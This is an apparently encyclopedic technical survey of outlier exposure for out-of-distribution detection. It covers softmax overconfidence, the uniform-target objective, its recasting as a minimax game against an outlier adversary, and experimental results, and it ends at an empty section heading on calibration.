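# Outlier exposure as a minimax problem: how chosen out-of-distribution data shapes a model's uncertainty

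## Predictive uncertainty and training on outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as images or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Ordinary training uses only in-distribution data, which are inputs from the distribution the model has to predict on. Outlier exposure adds a second set of inputs, the outliers, and a loss that falls as the model's predictions on them become less certain. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gave the method its name. The method is mainly used to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which are inputs from any other distribution, so that a person or a more cautious system can take over. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the rest from text.

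### Class probabilities away from the training data

A neural classifier with K classes computes one real number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities are positive and sum to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and researchers commonly treat that probability as the model's confidence. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to raise the probability of the correct label on each training example. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), which is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

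This loss does not account for inputs from outside the training distribution. The softmax also has no output for "none of these", so the probabilities of the known classes sum to one for any input. This treats the classes in the training set as the only ones that exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained to separate cats from dogs that is shown a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares a feature that distinguishes the two animals, the model can label it as one of them with high confidence. Its training never required it to represent what sets both animals apart from aircraft.

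Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, on images that were not digits. The network gave its top digit an average probability of 87% on black-and-white versions of photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, and 91% on random Gaussian noise. An even spread would have given each of the ten digits a probability of 10%.

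These figures vary considerably between networks, as one would expect, because training does not control this behaviour. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a different digit classifier whose average confidence was only 49% on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and 46% on noise. But when they searched near each noise image for the version that gave the highest confidence, the average rose to 100%.

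They also proved that high confidence is unavoidable far enough from the origin for ReLU networks, a very common type built from units that output max(0, t). A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in a single region, where the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k for some fixed vector v_k and constant a_k. The gap between the largest logit and the rest then grows linearly with α, and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes share the same vector v_k within a region.

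The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled. But it does mean that dividing the logits by a constant after training, a popular way to reduce confidence, cannot fix the problem. Hein and colleagues contrast this behavior with that of radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distance to the training points and whose class probabilities become nearly even far from them.

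### Two posteriors and two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers use "posterior" to mean two things. One is the class posterior, p(y|x), which is the set of probabilities a model gives to the classes for one input. Any softmax classifier has one, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe fine-tuning a classifier "so that its posterior is more uniform" on outliers.

The weight posterior belongs to Bayesian models, which treat the weights w themselves as uncertain. Such a model starts from a prior distribution p(w) and uses Bayes' rule to obtain the distribution over weights after seeing the data D:

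p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To classify an input, it averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for networks with millions of weights, so practitioners average over a limited number of weight samples.

When a model averages predictions over many weight settings, the uncertainty in the result has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that remains even if the model is known. For example, a smudged digit may be a 4 or a 9, and more training data will not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. The most widely used formula for separating them uses Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all labels are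 equally likely. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference.

Suppose there are two classes and two equally probable weight settings. If both settings predict 50/50, the average is 50/50 and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one setting assigns probability 1 to class A and the other assigns probability 1 to class B, the average is still 50/50, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. An ordinary network has a single weight setting, so its epistemic uncertainty under this formula is always zero. Any uncertainty that outlier exposure produces in such a network therefore counts as aleatoric, even though it is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty.

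In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use each of the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. They say the entropy difference only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly wrong.

### The outlier exposure objective

For a classifier f, where f_c(x) is the probability of class c, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

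E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_out[H(U; f(x))]

over the weights. E_in is an average over labelled in-distribution examples (x, y), and the expression inside it is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, here called the in-distribution fit. E_out is an average over inputs from the outlier source, the dataset or distribution that supplies the training outliers. These inputs need no labels. U is the uniform target, a label distribution that gives each class probability 1/K, and H(U; f(x)) is the cross-entropy between that target and the model's prediction:

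H(U; f(x)) = −(1/K) Σ_c log f_c(x) = log K + KL(U ‖ f(x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. The outlier loss is therefore lowest, at log K, when the model spreads its probability evenly. With ten classes and natural logarithms, that minimum is 2.30. If the model puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others, the loss is 4.15. At 99.1% and 0.1%, it is 6.22. In both cases, nearly all of the loss comes from the nine low-probability classes.

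On an outlier, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class c is f_c(x) − 1/K, so each training step lowers the logits of classes whose predicted probability is above 1/K and raises the logits of those below it. On an in-distribution example, the derivative is f_c(x) − 1 for the correct class and f_c(x) for every other class. With ten digit classes, an outlier therefore has the same effect as a training example whose label is one-tenth "zero", one-tenth "one", and so on.

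The coefficient λ controls the trade-off between classification accuracy and uniform predictions on the outliers. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large value would sacrifice accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues chose values that left accuracy almost unchanged, 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They note that the class frequencies could replace the uniform target when some classes are much more common than others, but the uniform target worked well enough on their data.

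The objective constrains the class posterior on in-distribution data and the outlier source. The model's predictions on any other input depend on how the network generalises.

### Kinds of shift

Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two main ways. Under semantic shift, they belong to classes absent from training. Under covariate shift, the classes are familiar but the inputs look different. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs p(x) that leaves p(y|x) fixed, and semantic shift as the case where the training and test data have no class in common. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. For a system with no bicycle category, a bicycle is a semantic shift, and familiar objects seen at night are a covariate shift.

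Researchers disagree about whether covariate-shifted inputs should count as OOD. Earlier work either left them out of the tests or treated them as OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu object in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that this contradicts the basic aim of generalising beyond the training data. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts them as in-distribution because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. The choice matters for outlier exposure because the uniform target suits an input with no correct class but is the wrong label for the blurry photo.

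Outliers also range from near, which closely resemble the in-distribution data, to far, which hardly resemble it. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes them by type of shift, with near data showing only semantic shift and far data also showing covariate shift; other authors go by general similarity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes include automobiles and trucks, the pickup trucks in the related dataset CIFAR-100 are near and handwritten digits are far. Near outliers are usually harder to detect. The digit classifier that Hein and colleagues trained gave handwritten letters an average confidence of 82%, compared with 49% for the grey photographs.

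### Measuring detection

A detector gives each input an anomaly score and flags inputs that score above a threshold. The simplest score is the negative of the model's confidence. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A useless score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

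AUROC depends only on how the model's scores rank inputs, so a high AUROC is not evidence that the model's probabilities are sensible on OOD inputs. The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested was 87% confident about photographs on average, yet its AUROC for telling them from digits was 95%, because digits usually received even higher confidence.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives, and papers differ on which inputs are the positives. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positives, so they report the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) instead treat in-distribution inputs as positives and report the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts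 95% of in-distribution inputs.

The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values for the same detector. If 90% of OOD inputs score above every in-distribution input and the other 10% score below every in-distribution input, AUROC is 90% under either convention. Catching 95% of the OOD inputs requires a threshold below all the in-distribution scores, so FPR95 as Hendrycks and colleagues define it is 100%. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, it is 10%.

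After outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 9.5%, and Wang and colleagues report 12.41%. The difference doesn't show which result is better, because the two percentages count errors on different groups of inputs and the two teams used different outlier sources. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) avoids the confusion by calling Hendrycks and colleagues' measure a false negative rate. Papers still differ on which inputs they treat as positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses in-distribution inputs, and Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers that never state their choice.

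Results also depend heavily on the OOD test dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set one CIFAR-10 detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. The detector then missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday objects, but 51% of those from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

### The questions in dispute

The objective doesn't specify where the outliers come from, and much of the later argument is about who should choose them. A researcher can pick a broad, fixed dataset, a generator can produce outliers during training, or an adversary can search for the outliers that the model handles worst. The adversarial search turns training into the min-max problem that Wang and colleagues pose.

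A second dispute concerns what the resulting uncertainty means. Li and colleagues separate uncertainty about which known class is correct from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A model can give two classes similar probabilities for a smudged digit, even when the digit is typical of the training data. Outlier exposure changes the class probabilities, but in their view this does not make them a measure of whether the input comes from the training distribution.

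It is also unclear how far the uncertainty carries over to inputs unlike the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues report that what a model learns from one outlier dataset generalises to unseen ones. A closely related method trains a separate output to tell in-distribution from OOD examples. Valdenegro-Toro expects this method to do well on the OOD datasets used in training but fail on others, because the possible OOD inputs are almost infinite. He recommends it only where the OOD data are known in advance.

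## The training objective as a game over outliers

Nobody can list in advance every kind of OOD input that a classifier will meet. One response is to train the classifier on whichever outliers it currently handles worst. The outlier exposure objective then becomes

min_f { E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[H(U; f(x))] }

Here Q is a distribution over outlier inputs, and 𝒬 is the set of permitted distributions. The inner maximisation is the outlier adversary, which picks the Q in 𝒬 with the highest outlier loss for the given model. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) poses the problem in this general form and requires only that 𝒬 include the outliers the researcher already has. If 𝒬 includes nothing else, the maximum has no effect and the formula is the original objective of Hendrycks and colleagues.

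Some papers write the game with log-likelihood as the payoff instead of loss. Changing the sign turns each minimum into a maximum and each maximum into a minimum, so the same game reads

max_f { E_in[log f_y(x)] + λ min_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[(1/K) Σ_c log f_c(x)] }

One paper may therefore call a problem minimax while another calls the same problem maximin. The order of play is the important part, and it is the same in both formulas. The model is fixed first, and the adversary then responds to it.

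### The best predictions for a fixed outlier distribution

Suppose that the adversary always plays one distribution, with density p_out, and that the model is flexible enough to choose its class probabilities separately at every input. Let p_in be the density of in-distribution inputs and q(c|x) the probability that the model gives to class c. A single input x then contributes

−Σ_c [p_in(x) p(c|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] log q(c|x)

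to the loss. The bracket is a weight for class c. A sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, which add up to p_in(x) + λ p_out(x). The best class posterior is therefore

q(y|x) = [p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and an input whose true label is certain, the true class gets probability 1.005/1.05, or about 0.96, if the outlier density is a tenth of the in-distribution density. It gets 1.05/1.5 = 0.70 if the densities are equal, and 1.5/6 = 0.25 if outliers are ten times as dense. Outliers add the same weight to every class, so they change the model's confidence but not which class is most probable.

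In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) use the same formula as a probability model of the data. In their model, λ is the odds that an input is an outlier, so λ = 0.5 means that one input in three is an outlier.

Where both densities are zero, the formula becomes 0/0 and the objective allows any prediction. This is a problem for ReLU networks, which Hein and colleagues proved can become arbitrarily confident far from the origin.

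Meinke and Hein close the gap by computing the formula explicitly, using mixtures of Gaussians to estimate both densities. If every Gaussian in the outlier mixture is wider than every one in the in-distribution mixture, the outlier density dominates far from the training data. They prove that the predictions there approach 1/K, however confident the underlying ReLU classifier is. They can also certify low confidence throughout a ball around a given point. They searched such balls around noise images for the most confident prediction. Every other detection method they tested failed on at least one dataset, while their own model's confidence provably stayed below 1.1/K.

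### Two quantities in one score

The best posterior combines two separate estimates. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make this visible by writing p(i|x) for the probability that an input comes from the in-distribution, which equals p_in(x)/[p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]. The formula becomes

q(y|x) = p(i|x) p(y|x, i) + [1 − p(i|x)]/K

where p(y|x, i) is the label distribution among in-distribution inputs. A detector that scores inputs by their highest class probability therefore responds both to where the input came from and to how clear its label is. For telling in-distribution data from the training outliers, p(i|x) alone would be the best score. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states the same result as a likelihood ratio: the optimal score is p_out(x)/p_in(x), which does not depend on the labels at all.

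The mixture can rank inputs in the wrong order. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, a digit in a region with no outliers that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 has a confidence of 0.50. An unambiguous digit in a region where outliers are as dense as in-distribution data has a confidence of 0.70. The detector flags the ambiguous digit first, even though it is certain to be in-distribution.

Other methods that train on outliers estimate the same two quantities. A binary discriminator trained to separate in-distribution data from outliers estimates p(i|x). A classifier with an extra "background" class for outliers gives p(i|x) as one minus the probability of that class, while the highest probability among its real classes is p(i|x) times the label confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and training schedule, using training outliers from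 OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The table shows the percentage of OOD images each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

| Method | Score | Mean over seven unseen datasets | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | highest class probability | 53.01 | 60.43 | 63.71 |
| Outlier exposure | highest class probability | 15.20 | 54.05 | 3.46 |
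| Discriminator sharing a network with a classifier | p(i\|x) | 19.56 | 77.50 | 0.04 |
| Same network | p(i\|x) times label confidence | 16.00 | 58.80 | 0.61 |

As the theory predicts, the discriminator was almost perfect on new images from the source of its training outliers, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. The label information that makes the confidence score suboptimal in theory seems to help when the test outliers differ from the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend the product score as the safest choice when the test outliers are unknown. However, outlier exposure, the background class and the shared discriminator differed little on average. Each accepted between 18% and 20% of OOD images across five combinations of in-distribution and outlier data, while the ordinary classifier accepted 61%.

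Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their equivalences hold only in the limit of unlimited data, and that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. The network design also affected their results. A discriminator with its own network accepted 23.49% of OOD images on average, while one that shared a network with the classifier accepted 19.56%, although both estimate the same quantity.

### Why the adversary needs limits

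Now suppose the permitted set contains every distribution and all in-distribution labels are certain. The adversary's best choice is to copy the in-distribution data. The two densities are then equal at every in-distribution input, and the model's best reply is to give 0.70 to the true class and 0.033 to each of the others. The outlier loss is then 3.10 on all of the data. The model can keep the loss at or below 3.10 everywhere else by never being more than 70% confident, so the adversary gains nothing by moving its outliers there. If the model became more confident on some in-distribution inputs, the adversary would put all its probability on them.

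Confidence therefore cannot exceed 0.70 on any input. The adversary's outliers are also indistinguishable from in-distribution data, so any score detects them at chance (50% AUROC).

This conclusion predates outlier exposure. *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2006) studies a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows the distribution P of normal inputs exactly and chooses a probability of rejecting each input, but may reject at most a fraction δ of normal inputs. The adversary then picks a distribution Q for the other class. The learner's goal is to reject as much of Q as possible.

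Against an unrestricted adversary, the learner can do no better than reject each input with probability δ. With δ = 5%, it misses 95% of the adversary's inputs. A deterministic learner misses all of them, because the adversary can concentrate on an input that the learner accepts.

To make the game nontrivial, El-Yaniv and Nisenson required Q to be far from P, with KL(Q ‖ P) at least some constant Λ. A lower bound on KL(P ‖ Q) would not work, because the adversary could make that divergence as large as it likes by giving almost no probability to one event that P produces, without otherwise changing its strategy. With the bound on KL(Q ‖ P), the adversary's best distribution covers at most two events, and the learner can find its own best strategy by solving a linear program. In their simulation with 50 possible events and δ = 5%, neither deterministic nor randomised learners did well when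 Λ was small. At larger values, the randomised learners made far fewer errors than the deterministic ones, until Λ became large enough for the deterministic learners to catch up.

Work on outlier exposure usually restricts the adversary in one of these ways:

- The adversary can only choose from a pool of real outliers. It may put more weight on the hard ones but cannot create new ones. Wang, Fang and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to any permitted set based on an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence.
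- The adversary can move each outlier anywhere within a small ball around it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), which studies attacks on two-class classifiers, describes such an adversary as choosing from a Wasserstein-∞ ball, a set of distributions in which no probability moves farther than the radius.
- The adversary can choose any distribution in an ordinary Wasserstein ball, which limits the average distance moved. Some outliers can then travel a long way if others stay put. Wang, Fang and colleagues use this version.
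- A generator produces the outliers, and some penalty or filter keeps it off the in-distribution data. *RODEO* (2025), a method for outlier detection under attack, starts from the hypothesis that training outliers should be diverse and close to the normal data but still conceptually distinguishable from it.

Restricting the adversary to a ball around real outliers keeps it off the in-distribution data only if the ball's radius is smaller than the distance from the outlier source to that data. Otherwise, the permitted set contains the in-distribution data and the game again has the 0.70 solution.

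### The order of play

Moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player knows what the first has done. Suppose one player picks a number a between 0 and 1 to minimise the loss (a − b)², and the other picks b between 0 and 1 to maximise it. If the minimiser moves second, it sets a = b and the loss is 0. If it moves first, its best choice is a = 1/2. The maximiser then picks b = 0 or b = 1, and the loss is 1/4.

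Minimax theorems give conditions under which the order of play does not affect the value of the game. John von Neumann proved the first in 1928, and Maurice Sion published a widely used generalisation in 1958. Under mild continuity conditions, the order does not matter if the loss is convex in the minimiser's choice and linear in the maximiser's, both players choose from convex sets, and the maximiser's set is compact. The outlier game satisfies these conditions when the model can be any function from inputs to class probabilities and the permitted set is convex and compact, because the loss −log q is convex in q and an expected loss is linear in Q. A researcher can then look for the Q whose best reply has the highest loss, using the pointwise formula to find that reply.

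The argument fails for network weights because the loss is not convex in them. The functions that a network can represent do not form a convex set either, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of the same size can compute. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) recovers an approximate version. It shows that the average of a small number of networks can come close to the equilibrium, and that one larger network can reproduce this average. The paper states the theorem for payoffs that are linear in each player's model. The logarithmic loss is not linear in the class probabilities, so the theorem applies to the outlier game only by analogy. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves a minimax theorem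 for two-class problems in which the classifier can be any measurable function and the adversary is confined to a closed ball around each input.

The order in which the detector and the adversary move can change the resulting model even when it doesn't change the value of the game. *Analyzing and Improving Generative Adversarial Training for Generative Modeling and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2020) shows this for a detector D that outputs the probability that an input is real data. If D moves first and the adversary is unrestricted, the best D outputs 1/2 on the data and at most 1/2 everywhere else. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is the adversary and moves first, and the discriminator D responds. D again outputs 1/2 on the data, and the value is still −log 4, but the generator's samples all lie on the data, so nothing constrains D anywhere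 else.

The same is true of outlier exposure. If the adversary is committed to copying the data, a model that is 70% confident on the data and 100% confident everywhere else is a best response. The model is forced to keep its confidence low away from the data only if the adversary can still change its outliers in response.

In practice the adversary is a gradient search that can get stuck. Yin and colleagues trained D in two dimensions against an adversary that moved a set of starting points towards higher values of D. When all the starting points lay in one corner, the search never reached some regions, and D stayed above 1/2 there. Spreading them evenly over the space fixed this, and D then peaked only on the data. Yin and colleagues prove that training converges to such a solution if the starting points cover the whole space outside the data, D is flexible enough, and fitting the data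 does not change D elsewhere. In the experiment the peak was very shallow, with plotted values between 0.4988 and 0.5000. Such a detector can still have a high AUROC against ordinary outliers, but it does no better than chance against the adversary's best choice.

### The uniform target as a minimax answer

So far the adversary has chosen inputs but not labels. Suppose it also chooses each outlier's label from the K classes after seeing the model's prediction. Under logarithmic loss, the adversary picks the class with the lowest predicted probability. That probability cannot exceed 1/K, so the model's worst-case loss is at least log K, and only the uniform prediction achieves this minimum.

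Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give the general result, which they trace back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979. If the true label distribution could be any member of a closed convex set, predicting the member with the highest entropy minimises the worst-case expected logarithmic loss. This prediction is uniform over all classes when the set contains every label distribution, but would be uniform over only the vehicle classes if a researcher knew that all outliers were vehicles. Grünwald and Dawid do not advocate the minimax approach, and they note that it has problems of its own.

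The argument fits outlier exposure only loosely. Under semantic shift, an outlier belongs to none of the K classes, so the uniform target is a hedge and does not describe the outlier's label. Where outliers overlap with in-distribution data, the uniform target is also not the worst case, because an opponent who could choose the labels would avoid the true class. In the example with equal densities, this would lower the model's confidence to 0.67 instead of 0.70.

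*AOE* (2026) challenges the uniform target on other grounds. Training on uniform labels shrinks the differences between the model's class predictions, and *AOE* argues that good detection requires moderating these differences rather than suppressing them. Its target for each outlier is the model's prediction, smoothed by dividing the logits by a learned temperature. The uniform target is the limit of infinite temperature, and the paper proves that this limit shrinks the differences more than the best finite temperature does. The smoothed target still favours the class the model already rates most likely, so it loses the uniform target's guarantee against the worst possible label.

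### Anomalies relative to a reference distribution

The choice of p_out also determines what counts as an anomaly. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, treat anomalies as inputs in regions where data are sparse. Sparsity has to be measured relative to something, so they fix a known reference distribution μ and let h(x) be the density of the data with respect to μ. An input is anomalous if h(x) is at most some threshold ρ.

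They then show that finding these inputs is an ordinary classification problem. They label the real data +1, draw artificial examples from μ, label those −1, and give them ρ times the total weight of the real data. The probability of the label +1 is h(x)/[h(x) + ρ], which exceeds 1/2 exactly when h(x) is above the threshold ρ. If μ is the outlier source and ρ is λ, this is the p(i|x) of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Practitioners were already training classifiers against artificial anomalies, and the result justifies this practice if they choose the sampling distribution well. This framework has no adversary because the researcher fixes μ in advance.

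Many older methods estimate the density of the data and reject inputs where it is low, which implicitly uses a uniform reference. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that rejecting low-density inputs is the best deterministic strategy against an adversary whose permitted set meets certain symmetry conditions, and that it is equivalent to classifying the data against a uniform second class. Their later *Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) turns this equivalence into an algorithm for continuous inputs.

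Without the symmetry conditions, rejecting the rarest inputs can be a mistake. In one example, three events have probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, and the learner may reject at most 10% of normal inputs, so it can reject either of the two rarer events but not both. If the adversary can only play (0.01, 0.02, 0.97), the learner does better by rejecting the second event, even though the first is rarer.

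For images, the uniform reference is a poor model of the outliers that matter. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking inputs by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal discriminator between the data and uniform noise. Learning to tell photographs of cats from noise teaches a model little about photographs of other things, which they see as further evidence of why density models detect OOD images badly. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) responds that density is not inherently a bad score, since thresholding the in-distribution density gives the best possible AUROC if OOD inputs are uniform. The difficulty is finding a representation in which they are, because a distribution that is uniform over pixel values need not be uniform over a network's internal features. The paper accepts that outlier exposure can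 do much better when the researcher has some idea in advance of where OOD inputs are likely to lie.

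## The case for one broad, fixed set of outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues replace the adversary with one large, fixed collection of real images or sentences, chosen before training. They accept that modelling the full data distribution is difficult, but argue that a detector doesn't need such a model. A network trained to separate its own data from a wide variety of outliers learns cues, which they call heuristics, that also work on anomalies not seen in training. They argue that "real and diverse data is enough", whereas earlier researchers had assumed that training outliers must be synthetic or carefully selected to lie close to the in-distribution data.

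No theorem supports this claim, because the training objective does not constrain predictions on other kinds of input. The case therefore rests on experiments.

### The founding experiments

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They then fine-tuned a copy for 10 more epochs with the outlier loss added at λ = 0.5. The outliers for the CIFAR classifiers and for a classifier of SVHN house numbers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web. Those pictures were too coarse for Tiny ImageNet and for Places365, a set of scene photographs, so the classifiers for these datasets trained on outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 categories.

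To keep the test data separate, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from Tiny Images and every image in ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class dataset, from ImageNet-22K. Some earlier methods had tuned their settings for each kind of test anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues instead chose λ using validation outliers they created, such as uniform noise and in-distribution images cut into 16 patches and shuffled.

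For each classifier, the table shows averages over eight or nine OOD test sets, which range from Gaussian noise to photographs of textures and scenes. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD.

| In-distribution data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
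| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The method also worked on text. One classifier, which sorted posts from 20 newsgroups by topic, was trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. At a threshold that caught 90% of OOD text, outlier exposure cut the share of newsgroup posts wrongly flagged from 42.4% to 4.9%.

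The averages include some easy tests. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 were computer-generated noise or shapes, and after exposure the FPR95 on each was below 1%. On the five sets of photographs, the average still fell from 40.3% to 14.9%. Exposure helped least when the test images closely resembled the training data. When the CIFAR-100 classifier had to detect CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. When the Places365 classifier had to detect 69 kinds of scene missing from its training set, FPR95 did not improve (87.3% before and 87.5% after).

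The method can do better than these figures. Training a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start gave an FPR95 of 6.15%, compared with 9.5% after fine-tuning, but took more time and sometimes more memory. Using the outlier loss H(U; f(x)) as the anomaly score, instead of the highest class probability, also cut FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from 14.0% to 7.5%. The loss depends on the probabilities of all the classes, while the highest class probability ignores how the remainder is spread over the others.

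Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the idea to a model that estimates the probability density of images and has no classes. After training on CIFAR-10, this model usually gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC for detecting them was only 15.8%. Fine-tuning the model to assign lower density to the outliers raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

### Which outliers work

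The outliers in a fixed set have to be well chosen. When Hendrycks and colleagues used in-distribution images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. Real photographs also worked better as outliers than images from a generative adversarial network.

The variety of the outliers also mattered. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers were CIFAR-10 images, which are real photographs but show only ten kinds of object. The reverse experiment trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from increasing numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. Detection was measured by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more OOD inputs with fewer false alarms. These tests had one OOD input for every five in-distribution ones, so random guessing would score about 17%.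 Average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. In the main experiment, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUPR of 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with Tiny Images.

Adding classes normally adds images as well, so this experiment alone does not separate variety from size. Comparing two outlier sets of 50,000 images separates them better. Limiting Tiny Images to that size made detection negligibly worse, while the CIFAR-10 training set hardly helped the CIFAR-100 classifier. The main experiments often used only about 1% of Tiny Images because fine-tuning was so short. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) later tested exposure with a few outlier images, with one, and with none.

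The training outliers did not have to resemble the test anomalies. The house-number classifier trained on natural photographs as outliers, yet its FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on emojis and other icons and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. This is the best evidence that the cues carry over, although house numbers are an easy case where the ordinary classifier already did well. The exact source of text also mattered little. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC by less than one percentage point.

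Closeness to the in-distribution data did matter with respect to format. Detection on text improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the in-distribution text. Without this step, a network can meet the training objective by learning a superficial difference in format. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same problem with images. If they resized the outliers with a different algorithm from the one used for the in-distribution images, a discriminator could separate the two perfectly in training and still fail on every new OOD dataset.

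### Giving more weight to hard outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried online hard example mining, which is close to the outlier adversary because it gives more weight to the outliers the classifier handles worst. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made the classifier slightly worse at detecting noise and other images without plausible local detail. They conclude that training on hard outliers does not necessarily give a detector all the cues it needs.

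This result is consistent with the minimax view. Training against an adversary that reweights a pool of photographs protects the model only against other mixtures of those photographs. Noise is outside the pool, so changing the weights could worsen performance on it. The experiment is also weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for either effect and reweighting existing outliers is a much more limited attack than altering them.

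### Calibration on mixed data

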